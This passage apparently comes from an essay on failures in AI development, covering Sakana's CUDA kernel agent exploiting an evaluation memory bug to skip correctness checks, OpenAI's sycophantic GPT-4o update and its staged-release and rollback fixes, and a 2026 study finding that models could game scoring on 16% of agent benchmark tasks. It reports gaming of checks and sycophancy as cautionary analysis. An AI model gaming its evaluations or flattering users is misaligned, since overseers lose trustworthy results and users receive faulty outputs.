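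A faster kernel comes with an effect claim, that it runs faster, and a preservation claim, that it still computes the same result. Sakana's evaluation was supposed to test both, but Sakana's system found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check in some cases, according to the newsletter Import AI (2025).

Once a kernel can avoid that check, its measured speed means very little, because the easiest way to speed up a calculation is to leave some of it out. If a kernel that does the full calculation takes 10 milliseconds and a broken one takes 0.1, the evaluation records a hundredfold improvement. A company that trusted this result could have introduced errors into every model it trained with the broken kernel.

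Outsiders found the problem within days by running the published kernels. One user measured a threefold slowdown where Sakana had reported a speed-up, according to *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model*, a news story reposted on Kowatek's blog. Lucas Beyer, then at OpenAI, said the original code was wrong in a subtle way. Sakana walked back its claims and, in a statement preserved on Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer* page, thanked the readers who had tested its kernels. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) describes the statement as an admission that the system might still cheat on benchmarks.

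Readers could catch the error because Sakana had published the kernels. Nobody outside a company will rerun new training code that an internal agent proposes, so the company has to arrange an independent test itself. That test should use a separate evaluation program.

### Staged release and rollback

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would formally treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on testers' impressions or indirect measurements, even when A/B tests look good. It also added sycophancy tests, promised to list known limitations even for small updates, and planned an extra "alpha" stage for some updates, in which volunteers try the model and give feedback before launch.

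The rule about testers' impressions addresses the decision that OpenAI got wrong, and it would probably have stopped this update. It will also delay some good updates, because experienced testers can dislike a change that turns out to help users. For an ordinary update, a few days' delay seems much less harmful than releasing a sycophantic model to hundreds of millions of people.

A staged release gives a new model to a few people first and to more people only if nothing goes wrong. This limits how many users a bad change can reach, but each stage can only catch problems that somebody measures or reports. The A/B test of GPT-4o was one such stage, and its results wrongly favored the update. Short stages also miss slow effects. OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

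Rollback means putting the previous model back into service. A company needs the old checkpoint, a system that can still run it, and somebody with the authority to make the switch. The GPT-4o case shows that even a well-equipped company may need a day to do this safely, so it is worth preparing a quick temporary fix, such as a new system prompt. Rollback does not undo actions that users have already taken on a bad model's advice.

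Restoring an old version of a model also works less well once a fault has spread to other models. OpenAI could retire the Nerdy personality, but it could not remove the goblins from GPT-5.5 by restoring an old version of GPT-5.4. Redwood has the same concern about reasoning, since OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the outputs of earlier ones. A company that lets agents use a new model to write training data should therefore record which model wrote each example, so that it can remove that model's examples from later training runs if the model turns out to have a side effect.

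### How often such failures happen

These cases do not give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many comparable changes companies made without trouble, or with trouble they never noticed. For example, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, but each combined many smaller adjustments, so one update that went wrong is almost no evidence of how many of those adjustments had side effects.

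The published cases probably also overrepresent failures that users could see. Users complained about sycophancy within days, and goblins are easy to spot. The errors in grading reasoning, however, affected several generations of OpenAI's models before a scan found them. In its earlier article about Anthropic's errors, Redwood had praised OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" in keeping its models' reasoning out of training. Neither organization had found the mistake by then, although Redwood was well informed and looking for this kind of mistake, and OpenAI had an explicit policy against it.

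A systematic search gives better evidence of how common a fault is. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks for AI agents. Leading models could game the scoring of 323 of them, or 16%, when given only the task description. This measures how many tasks are open to the kind of failure Sakana had, not how often agents exploit them in practice. It is still a strong reason for a company to test its scoring programs before letting agents optimise against them.

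Case reports are also weak evidence about causes. OpenAI called its explanation of the GPT-4o update an early assessment and did not report retraining the model without the new reward, so the reward's exact contribution is uncertain. Google's explanation is more convincing because the company did a comparison run, though its models were much less important.

People were responsible for most of these changes, so we also cannot tell from these cases whether AI agents would make such mistakes more or less often. Redwood expects the mistakes to become more likely as companies hand over more development to AI, because current models mainly try to do well in ways that training might check. But an agent could apply a simple rule, such as keeping reasoning away from the reward program, more consistently than a busy engineer would. OpenAI's scan could help settle this for one type of error if the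 company recorded whether a person or an AI wrote each faulty piece of training code.
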